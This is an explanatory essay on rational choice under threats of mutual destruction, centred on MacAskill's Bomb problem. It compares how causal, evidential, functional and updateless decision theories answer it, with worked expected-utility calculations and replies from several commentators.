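# The Bomb Problem and Decisions Under Threats of Mutual Destruction

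## Why are threats of mutual destruction hard for theories of rational choice?

A threat is a declared plan to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying out the plan would also leave the threatener worse off. If carrying it out would ruin both sides, it is a threat of mutual destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gives some examples in *Strategy of Conflict*: a driver who threatens to hit any car that does not give way, a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents of wages, and a government that threatens massive retaliation for small encroachments.

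Decision theory is the study of what an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Game theory is the study of the same question when the result also depends on what other agents choose. Threats of mutual destruction are hard for both because people who would refuse a ruinous demand tend not to receive one, so it is better to be that kind of person. But once someone has received the threat, refusing looks like the worst choice available.

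### A small threat game

In a two-player game, a threatener moves first and either threatens a victim or leaves them alone. If threatened, the victim either yields, doing what the threatener demands, or refuses. We assume for now that a refused threat is carried out automatically. The numbers below are utilities, which measure how much each player wants an outcome.

| What happens | Threatener | Victim |
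|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the victim yields | 10 | −10 |
| Threat, and the victim refuses | −100 | −100 |

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, from the last move to the first. A threatened victim gets −10 by yielding and −100 by refusing, and so yields. The threatener foresees this and makes the threat, because it brings 10 rather than 0.

Now suppose the victim is certain to refuse and the threatener knows it. A threat would give the threatener −100, and leaving the victim alone gives 0, so the threatener makes no threat and the victim keeps 0. The payoffs in the table are the same as before, and the victim is 10 better off only because the threatener expects a refusal.

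In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), the political scientist Branislav Slantchev finds the same pattern in a game of military escalation, where a challenger escalates against a defender who is sure to capitulate and holds back from one who is sure to resist. He also explains why game theorists distrust some solutions in which a plan to resist deters the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. The small game above has two (leaving aside strategies that involve chance): "threaten, yield" and "leave alone, refuse". In the second, planning to refuse does the victim no harm, because the victim never has to carry out the plan. Slantchev objects that such plans are optimal only when judged from the start of the game. If the threatener did make the threat, the victim would no longer want to refuse.

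Reinhard Selten's stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, therefore requires best replies at every point in the game, including points the players never reach. Only "threaten, yield" meets this standard, so the textbook solution rules out the outcome the victim would have preferred.

### Credibility and commitment

The same objection applies to the threatener. If the game is extended by one move, the threatener must choose, after a refusal, between carrying out the threat, with a payoff of −100, and backing down, with a payoff of −1 for the loss of face. The threatener would back down. The victim can foresee this and refuses, so the threat is not worth making.

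A threat is credible when the threatener would want to carry it out if the time came. In Slantchev's escalation game, a weak challenger loses 12 by attacking and 10 by backing down, so he would back down if the defender resisted. The defender would therefore resist, and the challenger never starts. In a second version, the challenger is tough. He loses only 1 in a war, while the defender loses 15, so he would attack if she resisted. She prefers capitulation at −10 to war at −15, and the challenger wins without fighting.

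Threats of mutual destruction lack this kind of credibility almost by definition. Schelling observes that the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before the event or after it. But he does have an incentive to bind himself to do so, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. In Schelling's words, "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment."

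Binding oneself in this way is called commitment. A commitment is a device, promise or disposition that fixes a later choice in advance. Schelling's driver commits by speeding up until he cannot stop, which leaves the other driver with the last chance to avoid the crash. In another lecture of *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) lists further methods, including automatic retaliation, delegation to someone less tempted to back out, and destroying one's own line of retreat. He also calculates the benefit of destroying one's line of retreat, using a game in which two sides in a crisis decide simultaneously whether to escalate. If both escalate, each loses 5; if only one does, that side gains 1 and the other loses 1. In the equilibrium that Slantchev finds most realistic, each side escalates with probability one fifth and can expect −0.2. A side that first visibly destroys its own option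 of backing down can expect 1, because the other side then gives way.

A victim can also commit to refusing. Schelling points out that if she has already done so, the threat cannot deter her, and a threatener who then commits to it only makes the disaster certain. The small game assumes that the threatener is already committed, since the threat is carried out automatically if the victim refuses. It remains open whether the victim also needs a device to commit her, or whether thinking clearly about the choice could be enough.

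### Acts, policies and the moment of choosing

To go further, the players need a way to handle uncertainty. The usual one is expected utility: for each option, multiply the utility of every possible outcome by its probability if one takes that option, and add up the results. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a probability q that the victim will refuse. Then

EU(threaten) = (1 − q) × 10 + q × (−100) = 10 − 110q.

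This is above zero only if q is below 1/11, or about 9%, so even a 10% chance of refusal deters this threatener.

For the victim, it matters whether we evaluate acts or policies, and whether we use prior or updated probabilities. An act is what an agent does in its current situation, while a policy is a rule for what the agent will do given each thing it might observe. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it observes which situation it is in, and it updates them after observing something.

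Let the threatener be a predictor, meaning someone who forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the choice is made. Say that the forecast is right 99% of the time, whatever the victim's policy, and that the threatener makes a threat exactly when he forecasts that the victim would yield. By the prior, the two policies compare as follows:

- Yield if threatened: the threat comes with probability 0.99, so the expected utility is 0.99 × (−10) = −9.9.
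- Refuse if threatened: the threat comes only by mistake, with probability 0.01, so the expected utility is 0.01 × (−100) = −1.

Before any threat arrives, the policy of refusing is better than the policy of yielding by 8.9. When a threat arrives, the victim updates her probability of facing one to 1. The act of yielding is then worth −10 and refusing is worth −100, so yielding is better by 90.

Neither calculation contains a mistake. The victim's utilities are the same in both, and between the two she learns only that the threat is real. Expected utility alone does not determine which calculation should guide her, and theories of rational choice disagree about which one should.

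### Four theories and Newcomb's problem

Philosophers usually compare these theories on a case with no threat in it. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing.

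| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

As Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the matter out, the rival theories can share one formula,

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o),

where a is an act, o runs over the possible outcomes and U(o) is the utility of each. The theories disagree about what "the probability of o if a" means. (Treat dollars as utility in what follows.)

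Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of an outcome, given the evidence that I act a certain way. One-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full, so it is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes. The predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If the probability that the box is full is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends two-boxing.

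Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or simulates that procedure. The predictor made her forecast by modelling the procedure, so the agent imagines the forecast changing along with the choice. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so FDT recommends one-boxing. EDT gives the same answer, but it takes account of any correlation between the act and the world, while FDT counts only those that exist because something depends on the same procedure. But an FDT agent has to reason about what would be different if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory general account of how to do this.

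Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends following the policy with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior, even after the agent observes more. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) trace UDT to a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai and identify two ideas in it: the agent chooses among policies before it updates, and it treats its choice as the output of an algorithm that gives the same answer wherever it runs. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has nothing to observe before choosing, so the policy is "take one box". UDT is closely related to FDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that in their preferred version of FDT, the agent also chooses among policies.

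Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports that after more than fifty years of debate, there is no consensus in sight on which answer is right. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. Two-boxers respond by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whatever the friend sees, she will advise taking both boxes. Two-boxers add that the riches of one-boxers prove little, since people in business class are richer than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich.

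The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a compromise that also applies directly to threats. A causal decision theorist can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, and still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this compromise. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to a choice in advance, it should also be rational to act, predictably, as though one had done so, and that actually binding oneself only wastes resources.

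In the threat case, CDT and EDT both recommend yielding once the threat has arrived, because both work from the updated probabilities. UDT recommends refusing, as does FDT, provided that the threatener's forecast rests on a model of the victim's decision procedure. Yet Soares and Fallenstein note that CDT, when used beforehand to decide what kind of agent to send into such a situation, favours building one that refuses. A follower of CDT can therefore want to be disposed to refuse, but regard refusing as a mistake once the threat arrives. The problem for a follower of UDT is that, in the one case in a hundred where the forecast is wrong, she is ruined by following a policy that brings benefits only in other cases.

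### Two senses in which destruction can be "safe"

People sometimes call the destructive option in these cases the safe one, which can mean two different things.

Destruction may be the safe option because its outcome is certain, while the alternative is a gamble. One of Schwarz's exercises has the same structure: a choice between £10 for sure and a coin flip for £20 or nothing. If utility equals the amount of money, both options are worth 10. Someone who strictly prefers the sure £10 must think either that the second ten pounds matters less than the first, or that the spread of outcomes matters in itself. Now suppose that certain destruction is worth −100 and the alternative is an even chance of 0 or −300, where −300 stands for something worse than death, such as years of torture. The gamble is worth −150, so destruction is the better choice. This argument doesn't involve a predictor or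 a policy, but it does require an outcome worse than destruction. If destruction is the worst thing that can happen, the gamble cannot turn out worse and might turn out better, so caution gives no reason to choose certain destruction.

Destruction may also be safe by policy, meaning that it follows from the rule that was best in advance. This is the only sense that fits refusal in the small game. Once the threat has arrived, yielding brings −10 for certain and refusing brings −100 for certain, so there is no risk to be cautious about. The only reason to refuse is that, under the prior, the policy of refusing was worth −1 and the alternative −9.9. Someone who defends refusal on this ground has to show that threateners respond to the victim's policy, and that the merit of a policy carries over to the act it requires, even in the unlucky case where the act is ruinous. The Bomb problem, which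 William MacAskill published in 2019, tests the second claim with an agent who can see its death coming and has a cheap way out. A government would need the same claim to justify retaliating after nuclear deterrence has failed.

A real refusal can draw on both senses. A hostage might say that captivity would be worse than death, and also that people who give in invite more kidnappings. The first claim is about how bad and how likely captivity is, and it would hold even if no kidnapper learned what she chose. The second depends on kidnappers learning her choice or correctly predicting it.

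## What happens in the Bomb problem, and what does each theory recommend?

An agent who always refuses is ruined only if the predictor makes a mistake about her. In Bomb, the predictor has made that mistake, and the question is what she should do. The problem comes from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares.

### The case

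The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb, which will go off if she takes that box. In MacAskill's words, "you certainly will burn slowly to death."

A predictor, now long dead, forecast the agent's choice by running a simulation of her and watching what it did. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the forecast was Right, and put nothing there if the forecast was Left. The predictor has "a failure rate of only 1 in a trillion trillion", or 1 in 10²⁴. The predictor also left a note explaining that the forecast was Right and that Left therefore contains a bomb.

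MacAskill adds, "You are the only person left in the universe." The agent has a happy life but knows she will never again meet anyone or face a choice that somebody has predicted.

These last details remove the ordinary reasons for standing firm, since the agent has no reputation to protect and no future predictor will learn from what she does. Any reason to take Left has to come from the forecast the predictor has already made.

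The agent's payoffs in Bomb have the same structure as the victim's in the small threat game. In both, paying a small amount avoids disaster, and the danger arises mainly for people who would pay. Bomb isn't strictly a threat, though, because the predictor demands nothing and loses nothing if the bomb goes off.

### What the theories recommend

Let D be the number of dollars that counts as an equal loss to burning to death, and treat dollars as utility.

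The bomb is already in Left, and nothing the agent does now can remove it. Left therefore has a utility of −D and Right has a utility of −100, so CDT recommends Right.

EDT also recommends Right, although it agrees with FDT in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's choice is evidence about what a closed box contains. In the Bomb problem, she can see the bomb, so her choice is no further evidence about the contents, and she is certain to die if she takes Left.

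If the boxes were closed and there were no note, EDT would recommend Left, since Left is almost certainly empty given that the agent takes it. CDT would give no single answer, because its recommendation would depend on what the agent expects to do. An agent who expects to take Right should expect a bomb in Left and so has good reason to take Right, while one who expects to take Left should expect it to be empty and so has good reason to take it.

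An agent following FDT takes into account that the simulation ran her decision procedure. If that procedure chose Left, the simulation would have taken Left too, the predictor would have put no bomb there, and she would keep her $100. If it chose Right, there would be a bomb in Left and she would pay the $100. FDT therefore recommends Left, even though she is looking at a bomb.

MacAskill thinks this recommendation is worse than anything CDT or EDT is known to recommend. He also thinks it violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of every option's outcome should take the best one. Some defenders of FDT agree that it recommends Left. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), for example, accepts this and holds that Left is the right decision.

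### The calculation by the prior

The case for Left depends on how the policies "take Left" and "take Right" compare before the predictor makes the forecast. For now, assume that these are the only two policies the agent can have, and that the forecast is wrong with probability 1/10²⁴ under either one.

- Take Left: the forecast is almost always Left, so the box is empty and she loses nothing. With probability 1/10²⁴ the forecast is Right, and she dies. The expected cost is D/10²⁴.
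- Take Right: she pays $100 whatever the forecast. The expected cost is $100.

Left is the better policy whenever D/10²⁴ is less than 100, which means D is below 10²⁶. A sum of $10²⁶ is roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

Suppose that D is $10 million. The policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of 10⁷/10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, compared with $100 for the policy of taking Right. Once the agent has seen the bomb, however, the act of taking Left costs her $10 million and the act of taking Right costs her $100, so Right is better by $9,999,900.

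MacAskill describes the problem from the later point of view, with the bomb already in sight. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, argues that the earlier calculation is still relevant. He holds that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way for agents to get into it. In Bomb, the predictor's procedure and failure rate provide this, and they are enough to supply the prior by which UDT ranks policies. This clarifies the sense in which Left is supposed to be best, but a critic can still deny that an agent in front of a bomb should care about being best in that sense.

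The size of the numbers may also distort people's judgement. Another commenter on the critique imagines a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning the person who presses it to death. The commenter expects that most people wouldn't press it, although by the calculation above they should unless they value their lives at more than $10²⁶. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a fine of $1,000. The theories would still disagree, because an agent who sees the fine in Left loses $1,000 by taking that box and only $100 by taking Right, while the policy of taking Left is still far cheaper by the prior. That policy would be cheaper at any error rate below 10%.

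### What did the simulation see?

The calculation so far treats "take Left" as one policy. But the boxes are open, so the agent can respond differently to a bomb and to an empty box, which gives her four possible policies. It then matters whether the predictor's simulation of her saw a bomb or an empty box. MacAskill doesn't specify which, as Wei Dai, the originator of UDT, pointed out in a comment on the critique.

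The table gives the expected cost of each policy under both readings, with D = $10 million.

| If she sees a bomb in Left | If she sees Left empty | Cost if the simulation saw a bomb | Cost if the simulation saw an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $10⁻¹⁷ | $10⁻¹⁷ |
| Left | Right | just over $100 | about $10 million |
| Right | Left | just under $100 | $10⁻²² |
| Right | Right | $100 | $100 |

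The policy in the third row, "Right if there is a bomb, Left if the box is empty", illustrates how the entries are calculated. If the simulation saw a bomb, it took Right, so the predictor put a real bomb in Left and the real agent pays $100. She avoids paying only if the forecast was wrong, so the expected cost is a tiny amount below $100. If the simulation saw an empty box, it took Left, so the predictor left the real box empty and the real agent takes it for free. She finds a bomb and pays $100 only if the forecast was wrong, so the expected cost is 100/10²⁴ = 10⁻²² dollars.

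If the simulation saw a bomb, the best policy is to take Left whatever the agent sees. The theories disagree only on this reading, which MacAskill's account of FDT presupposes. He assumes that if the agent's algorithm outputs Left now, it also did so in the simulation. That follows if the agent and the simulation saw the same thing, but not if one saw a bomb and the other an empty box.

If the predictor's simulation saw an empty box, the best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. If an agent following this policy sees a bomb, she can infer that the predictor made a mistake. The predictor never tested her response to a bomb, so that response did not affect the forecast, and she gains nothing by being willing to take Left and burn. Wei Dai concludes that UDT recommends Right here, as intuition does.

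FDT gives the same answer if the agent applies it as Yudkowsky and Soares do in problems with observations. They treat "what my procedure outputs on seeing X" and "what it outputs on seeing Y" as separate variables, and the agent imagines changing only the one that matches what she sees. If the forecast depended on the other variable, changing her response to a bomb does not affect the forecast. All four theories then recommend Right, and Bomb is no longer an objection to FDT.

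### Could the agent be the simulation?

If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated, because both see the same relevant things. She therefore doesn't know whether taking Left will kill her or lead the predictor to leave the real box empty. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues on this basis that MacAskill is wrong to say that she takes Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn.

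How likely she is to be the simulation depends on what she is disposed to do. Suppose that there is one simulation, and that she gives equal weight to each occasion on which someone in her position sees a bomb. If she is disposed to take Left, the simulated agent always sees a bomb but the real one sees a bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases, so she is almost certainly the simulation. If she is disposed to take Right, both of them see a bomb nearly every time, and the chance that she is the real one is about a half. Switching to Left would then carry about a one-half chance of burning to death, so the possibility that she is a simulation gives her little reason to switch.

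Wei Dai describes an agent whom the argument wouldn't persuade, because she cares about what happens to her and not about what happens to her copies. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist once she has chosen, so the choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. She should therefore take Right. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, with nothing to mark which person in them is "me". Wei Dai sees this as a problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly have such values, but not to an AI, which its designers needn't make selfish in this way.

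In the same discussion under MacAskill's critique, another commenter replied that even this selfish agent would want to commit to Left before she opened her eyes. Wei Dai granted this, but thought she could still say that she had made no such commitment and that Right was now her rational choice.

FDT's recommendation doesn't depend on the agent's doubts about whether she is real. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* proposes a version in which the predictor analyses the agent's brain without running a simulation. She then can't be a simulation, so she can't take comfort in the thought that the bomb might not be real. FDT still recommends Left, because the prediction still depends on her decision procedure.

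### How can the note be informative?

The note causes a separate problem. If the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, and then reveals the forecast before she does it, she can do the opposite. The policy in the second row of the table is like this. A forecast of Left means an empty box, and she responds by taking Right. A forecast of Right means a bomb, and she takes Left. No forecast that she can read will come true, so the predictor cannot have a failure rate of 1 in 10²⁴ with this agent. (The open boxes reveal the forecast even without a note.)

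A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* considers an agent who may find no note, a note reporting a forecast of Left, or one reporting a forecast of Right. She has two possible responses to each, so she has 2³ = 8 policies. If the predictor's failure rate holds for all eight, including the policy of doing the opposite of what the note forecasts, true notes must be rarer than 1 in 10²⁴.

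The commenter then works out the best policy, assuming that the predictor leaves notes with a fixed probability and that these may be false. The best policy is to take Left if there is no note and Right if a note reports a forecast of Right. A note that reports a forecast of Left is worth trusting only if such notes are extremely reliable, which with D at $10 million means true at least 99.999% of the time. Under these assumptions too, an agent who follows FDT pays the $100 when she reads the note MacAskill describes.

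The note can be informative and the predictor accurate only if the predictor answers a different question. Stuart Armstrong, who has published academic work on decision theory, explained why in July 2026. If the predictor writes the note before running the simulation, the simulated agent can read it, but the wording can't depend on what that agent does. The bomb does depend on that, so the note carries no information about the bomb. If the predictor writes the note after the simulation, the note can be informative, but the simulated agent chose without reading it, so the predictor has tested a different situation from the one the real agent is in.

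Armstrong's solution is a predictor who forecasts counterfactual choices, meaning what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. The predictor simulates the agent reading the note that reports a forecast of Right and a bomb in Left. If the simulated agent takes Right, the predictor leaves that note and a bomb for the real agent. If she takes Left, the predictor leaves neither. An agent who takes Left will therefore almost certainly never read the note, but the predictor has still accurately forecast her response to it. Armstrong adds that such a predictor is in effect another player in a game, who responds to the agent's strategy.

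### Bomb*

A restatement of the problem from July 2026, called Bomb*, builds this kind of predictor into the description. Both boxes are transparent, and there is no note. A predictor named Omega, again long dead, forecast which box the agent would take if she saw a bomb in Left. Omega put a bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and put nothing there if it predicted she would take Left. The failure rate of 1 in 10²⁴ applies to that forecast. The agent sees a bomb in Left. Taking Right no longer costs money, because the last person in the universe would have little use for it. Instead, Right contains a glitter bomb, which would leave her with hours of cleaning.

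In Bomb*, Omega forecasts what the agent would do if she saw a bomb, so only the first column of costs in the table applies (if an afternoon of cleaning is as bad as losing $100). The best policy by the prior is to take Left whatever she sees. Omega can now accurately predict even a contrary agent, who would take Left if she saw a bomb and Right if she saw an empty box. Omega leaves the box empty because she would take Left on seeing a bomb, and that forecast is still correct when she sees the empty box and takes Right.

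The description also doesn't include a simulation. The agent has no particular reason to suspect that she is a simulation unless she believes that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must be conscious. A commenter on MacAskill's critique raises this possibility.

None of these repairs reduces the disagreement between the theories. In Bomb*, CDT and EDT recommend Right because the agent can see that Left would kill her. UDT and FDT recommend Left because an agent who takes Left when she sees a bomb will almost never be shown one.

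### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

*Bomb* closely resembles an older problem in which nobody is in danger: Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. One box holds $1,000. According to the rule in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing the million in it. If she does see the million, should she leave the $1,000 behind?

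Yudkowsky and Soares take the problem from a 2006 work by Drescher and analyze it with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. When the agent can see that the box is full, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT recommend taking both.

An agent following FDT compares the two outputs her procedure could give when she sees a full box. Let q be the probability that she takes both boxes if she finds the second one empty.

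- If the output is "one box", the second box is full with probability 0.99 and she gets $1,000,000. Otherwise it is empty, and she gets $1,000 with probability q. The total is 990,000 + 10q.
- If the output is "both boxes", the second box is full with probability only 0.01 and she gets $1,001,000. Otherwise it is empty, and she again gets $1,000 with probability q. The total is 10,010 + 990q.

She has no reason to leave $1,000 behind when the other box is empty, so q should be 1. The totals are then $990,010 and $11,000, so FDT recommends taking one box, as it would for any other value of q.

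Seeing the money changes EDT's answer from the one it gives in the original Newcomb's problem, just as seeing the bomb changes its answer in Bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent who follows EDT would pay for a blindfold, because she expects to end up poorer if she can see into the box. They count this against EDT because they think a rational agent should never expect to be harmed by information.

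Schwarz defends taking both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which guarantees the agent $1,000 more than taking one. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box ends up with a million dollars and that most of those who take both leave with $1,000, but he still thinks taking one box is irrational.

The theories divide over the transparent Newcomb's problem as they do over Bomb*, but the agent makes her sacrifice in very different circumstances. In the transparent Newcomb's problem, someone with a policy of taking one box sees a full box 99% of the time. Each time, she gives up $1,000 but leaves with a million that she has because of her policy. In Bomb*, someone with a policy of taking Left sees a bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases, but when she does, she sacrifices her life and has gained nothing from the policy. Someone could therefore find one-boxing attractive in the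 transparent Newcomb's problem and still be appalled by taking Left in Bomb*.

A small change to the rule removes most of this difference. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on finding it empty. An agent who would do so finds it full 99% of the time. She can then take both boxes, because the forecast concerned only what she would do if the second box were empty, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,001,000 = $990,990. An agent who always takes both boxes can expect $11,000. Judged by the prior probabilities, the best policy therefore requires an agent who sees that the second box is empty to take only that box and leave $1,000 in the other. As in Bomb*, she makes the sacrifice only in a case that her policy almost always prevents, but here she loses $1,000 rather than her life.

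## Is it irrational to choose a certain death for the sake of a policy?

UDT recommends Left in Bomb only if the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, so from here on "Bomb" means that version of the problem. An agent who sees the bomb and takes Left dies because she follows the policy that had the best prospects before the forecast. Whether she is irrational depends on whether a rational agent may ever take an option she knows is worse for her than another.

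### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks it is irrational to choose a certain death for the sake of a policy. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he treats Guaranteed Payoffs as a constraint on any plausible decision theory. He reasons that expected utility is a method for dealing with uncertainty, so an agent who is certain of every option's outcome doesn't need it and should simply take the best option.

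MacAskill has two answers to the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of anything about the world. First, if a proposition is part of an agent's evidence, she gives it probability 1, so whether she is certain of the bomb depends on what counts as evidence. Second, one could write a very similar principle for agents who are only nearly certain. The numbers in Bomb show how little certainty such a principle would need. Let burning to death again be as bad as losing $10 million, and let p be the agent's probability that the bomb is real. If she treats the contents of the box as fixed, her expected loss from Left is p × $10 million, which is more than the $100 price of Right whenever p is above 1 in 100,000.

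She might also doubt the predictor. A commenter on the critique thinks she is more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than to have seen a one in a trillion trillion failure, and recommends Right. But this kind of doubt doesn't by itself change what UDT recommends. Suppose her prior gives a one in a million chance to a fraud who puts a bomb in Left whatever she would do. The policy of taking Left then costs 10⁻⁶ × $10 million = $10 on average, which is less than $100, so UDT still recommends it. Yet when an agent with this policy sees a bomb, a fraud is 10¹⁸ times as likely as an honest predictor's mistake. UDT therefore recommends Left even though she is practically certain that her choice had no influence on the bomb. If anything, realistic doubts make MacAskill's objection stronger.

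Abram Demski replies that Bomb contains uncertainty even if the agent no longer has any. The description has to include the predictor's failure rate, because with a perfect predictor an agent who takes Left could never see a bomb, and the problem would describe a situation that her own choice rules out. He thinks that FDT could satisfy a version of Guaranteed Payoffs that applies only when there is no uncertainty in the prior. He also points out that the word "maximises" is part of what is in dispute, since CDT and EDT are the theories that fail to maximise expected utility in Bomb when it is calculated from the prior.

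A participant in a 2026 online debate about FDT offered a more ordinary counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent bets on a fair coin, winning $2 on heads and owing $1 on tails, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 to her. Nobody can force the loser to pay, but the other party can predict her and will honour the bet only if he expects her to do the same. If the coin lands tails, paying costs her a dollar and walking away costs nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs tells her to walk away. The other party foresees this, and she loses the chance to make such bets. A defender of the principle can accept all of this and reply that the agent has a reason to become someone who pays her debts, but that this doesn't make it rational to pay once the coin has landed.

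### Expected utility by the prior

Demski's alternative is to judge a decision theory by its prior optimality, which is the utility an agent can expect from following it, according to the prior that defines the decision problem. MacAskill had complained that "FDT gets the most utility" lacked a definite meaning, and this criterion gives it one.

CDT and EDT also disagree with FDT about what the problem is. Suppose we remove the predictor and say only that Left will burn the agent and Right will cost her $100. According to Demski, CDT and EDT treat this as the same problem as Bomb, while FDT treats it as a radically different one. An FDT agent choosing a strategy for Bomb gives the outcome in which she burns only a trillion-trillionth of the weight.

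MacAskill objects with an example about sandwiches. Someone expects to prefer avocado to hummus, but then tastes both and prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by their prior beliefs, yet they should obviously choose hummus.

Demski answers that prior optimality applies to policies, and a policy can depend on what I learn. Suppose my prior probability of preferring avocado to hummus was 70%, and the sandwich I prefer is worth 1 and the other 0. By the prior, "always take avocado" has an expected value of 0.7, and "take whichever I turn out to prefer" has an expected value of 1. Under the second policy, which is the best one, I take the hummus if I learn that I prefer it.

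A formula shows why the same reply leads to Left in Bomb. The expected utility of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ P(s if π) × U(s, π(s)),

where s runs over the things the agent might observe and π(s) is the act that the policy prescribes on observing s. My policy about sandwiches has no effect on which one I turn out to like, so P(s if π) is the same for every policy. I can then maximise the sum by choosing the best response to each observation separately, which is just what an agent who updates would do. In Bomb, the probability of seeing a bomb is 1/10²⁴ if the policy is to take Left on seeing one, and almost 1 if the policy is to take Right. The agent's response to the bomb changes how likely she is to see it, so the policy that is best overall can prescribe a terrible response to one observation.

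The sandwich example therefore doesn't refute prior optimality. But MacAskill has a more basic objection that the formula doesn't address. He sees no compelling reason to judge a choice by how well the agent does in possible worlds she isn't in.

### The gambler and the passenger

Demski compares the agent who finds a bomb to a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. The gambler may complain that the bet doesn't look so rational now, but it was still right to bet according to the odds. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes a commenter called Vaniver, who similarly likens critics of Left to people who call passengers morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

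These comparisons show that a bad result is no evidence that the policy was a bad one to have. But the gambler and the passenger chose before they knew the result and can't change their choices now, whereas the agent in Bomb knows the result and can still take Right. To be in the agent's position, the gambler would have to see the dice land while she could still take back her stake. The passenger would have to see the engine burning while the plane was still at the gate, and nobody would then tell him to stay in his seat because most flights are safe.

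Demski could reply that the predictor responds to the agent's policy, whereas engines don't respond to passengers' policies. That is true, and it makes the unenforced coin bet a better comparison, since the loser can still walk away and only people who wouldn't walk away get to bet. But whether the loser should pay is as controversial as whether the agent should take Left. The gambler comparison makes Left look reasonable only because it leaves out the moment when the gambler could back out.

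### Cutting off a leg

The gambler comparison also relies on the bomb being extremely rare. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) describes a case where following the policy normally leads to the sacrifice. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you and forecasts, with 99.9% accuracy, whether you would painfully cut off your leg for no benefit thirty years after waking. If it forecasts that you would, it wakes you. Otherwise you never wake up. Should you cut off your leg once the thirty years have passed?

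Let W be the value of waking and L the harm of losing the leg. Under the prior, the policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (W − L) and the policy of not cutting is worth 0.001 × W. Cutting is the better policy unless L is more than about 99.9% of W, so FDT recommends it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is crazy, since you are already awake and cutting off your leg can't make waking up any more likely.

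A defender of FDT can't call this agent unlucky, because 999 out of every 1,000 people with her policy have to give up a leg. But the defender can say that each of them has had thirty years of life that they would otherwise almost certainly have missed. This makes the case more like the transparent Newcomb's problem than like Bomb. Someone who rejects Left because it brings the agent nothing in return could still accept the loss of the leg. Bentham's Bulldog rejects both choices, because in each case the agent acts after any benefit from the policy has already arrived or failed to arrive.

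One reader answered the essay by arguing that nobody should judge a decision theory by cases too rare to meet in a million lifetimes. The reader thought Bentham's Bulldog wants never to do something silly within a situation, while Yudkowsky wants to choose in advance the algorithm that yields the most utility overall. Bentham's Bulldog replied that a single wrong verdict refutes a theory, however rare the case. He distinguished a wrong verdict from a bad result. Utilitarianism fails if it ever requires someone to do the wrong thing, he argued, but not if being a utilitarian turns out badly for someone. This is a reasonable standard for a theory of rational action, but it doesn't settle whether "take Left" is a wrong verdict or only a bad result, which is what the two of them disagree about.

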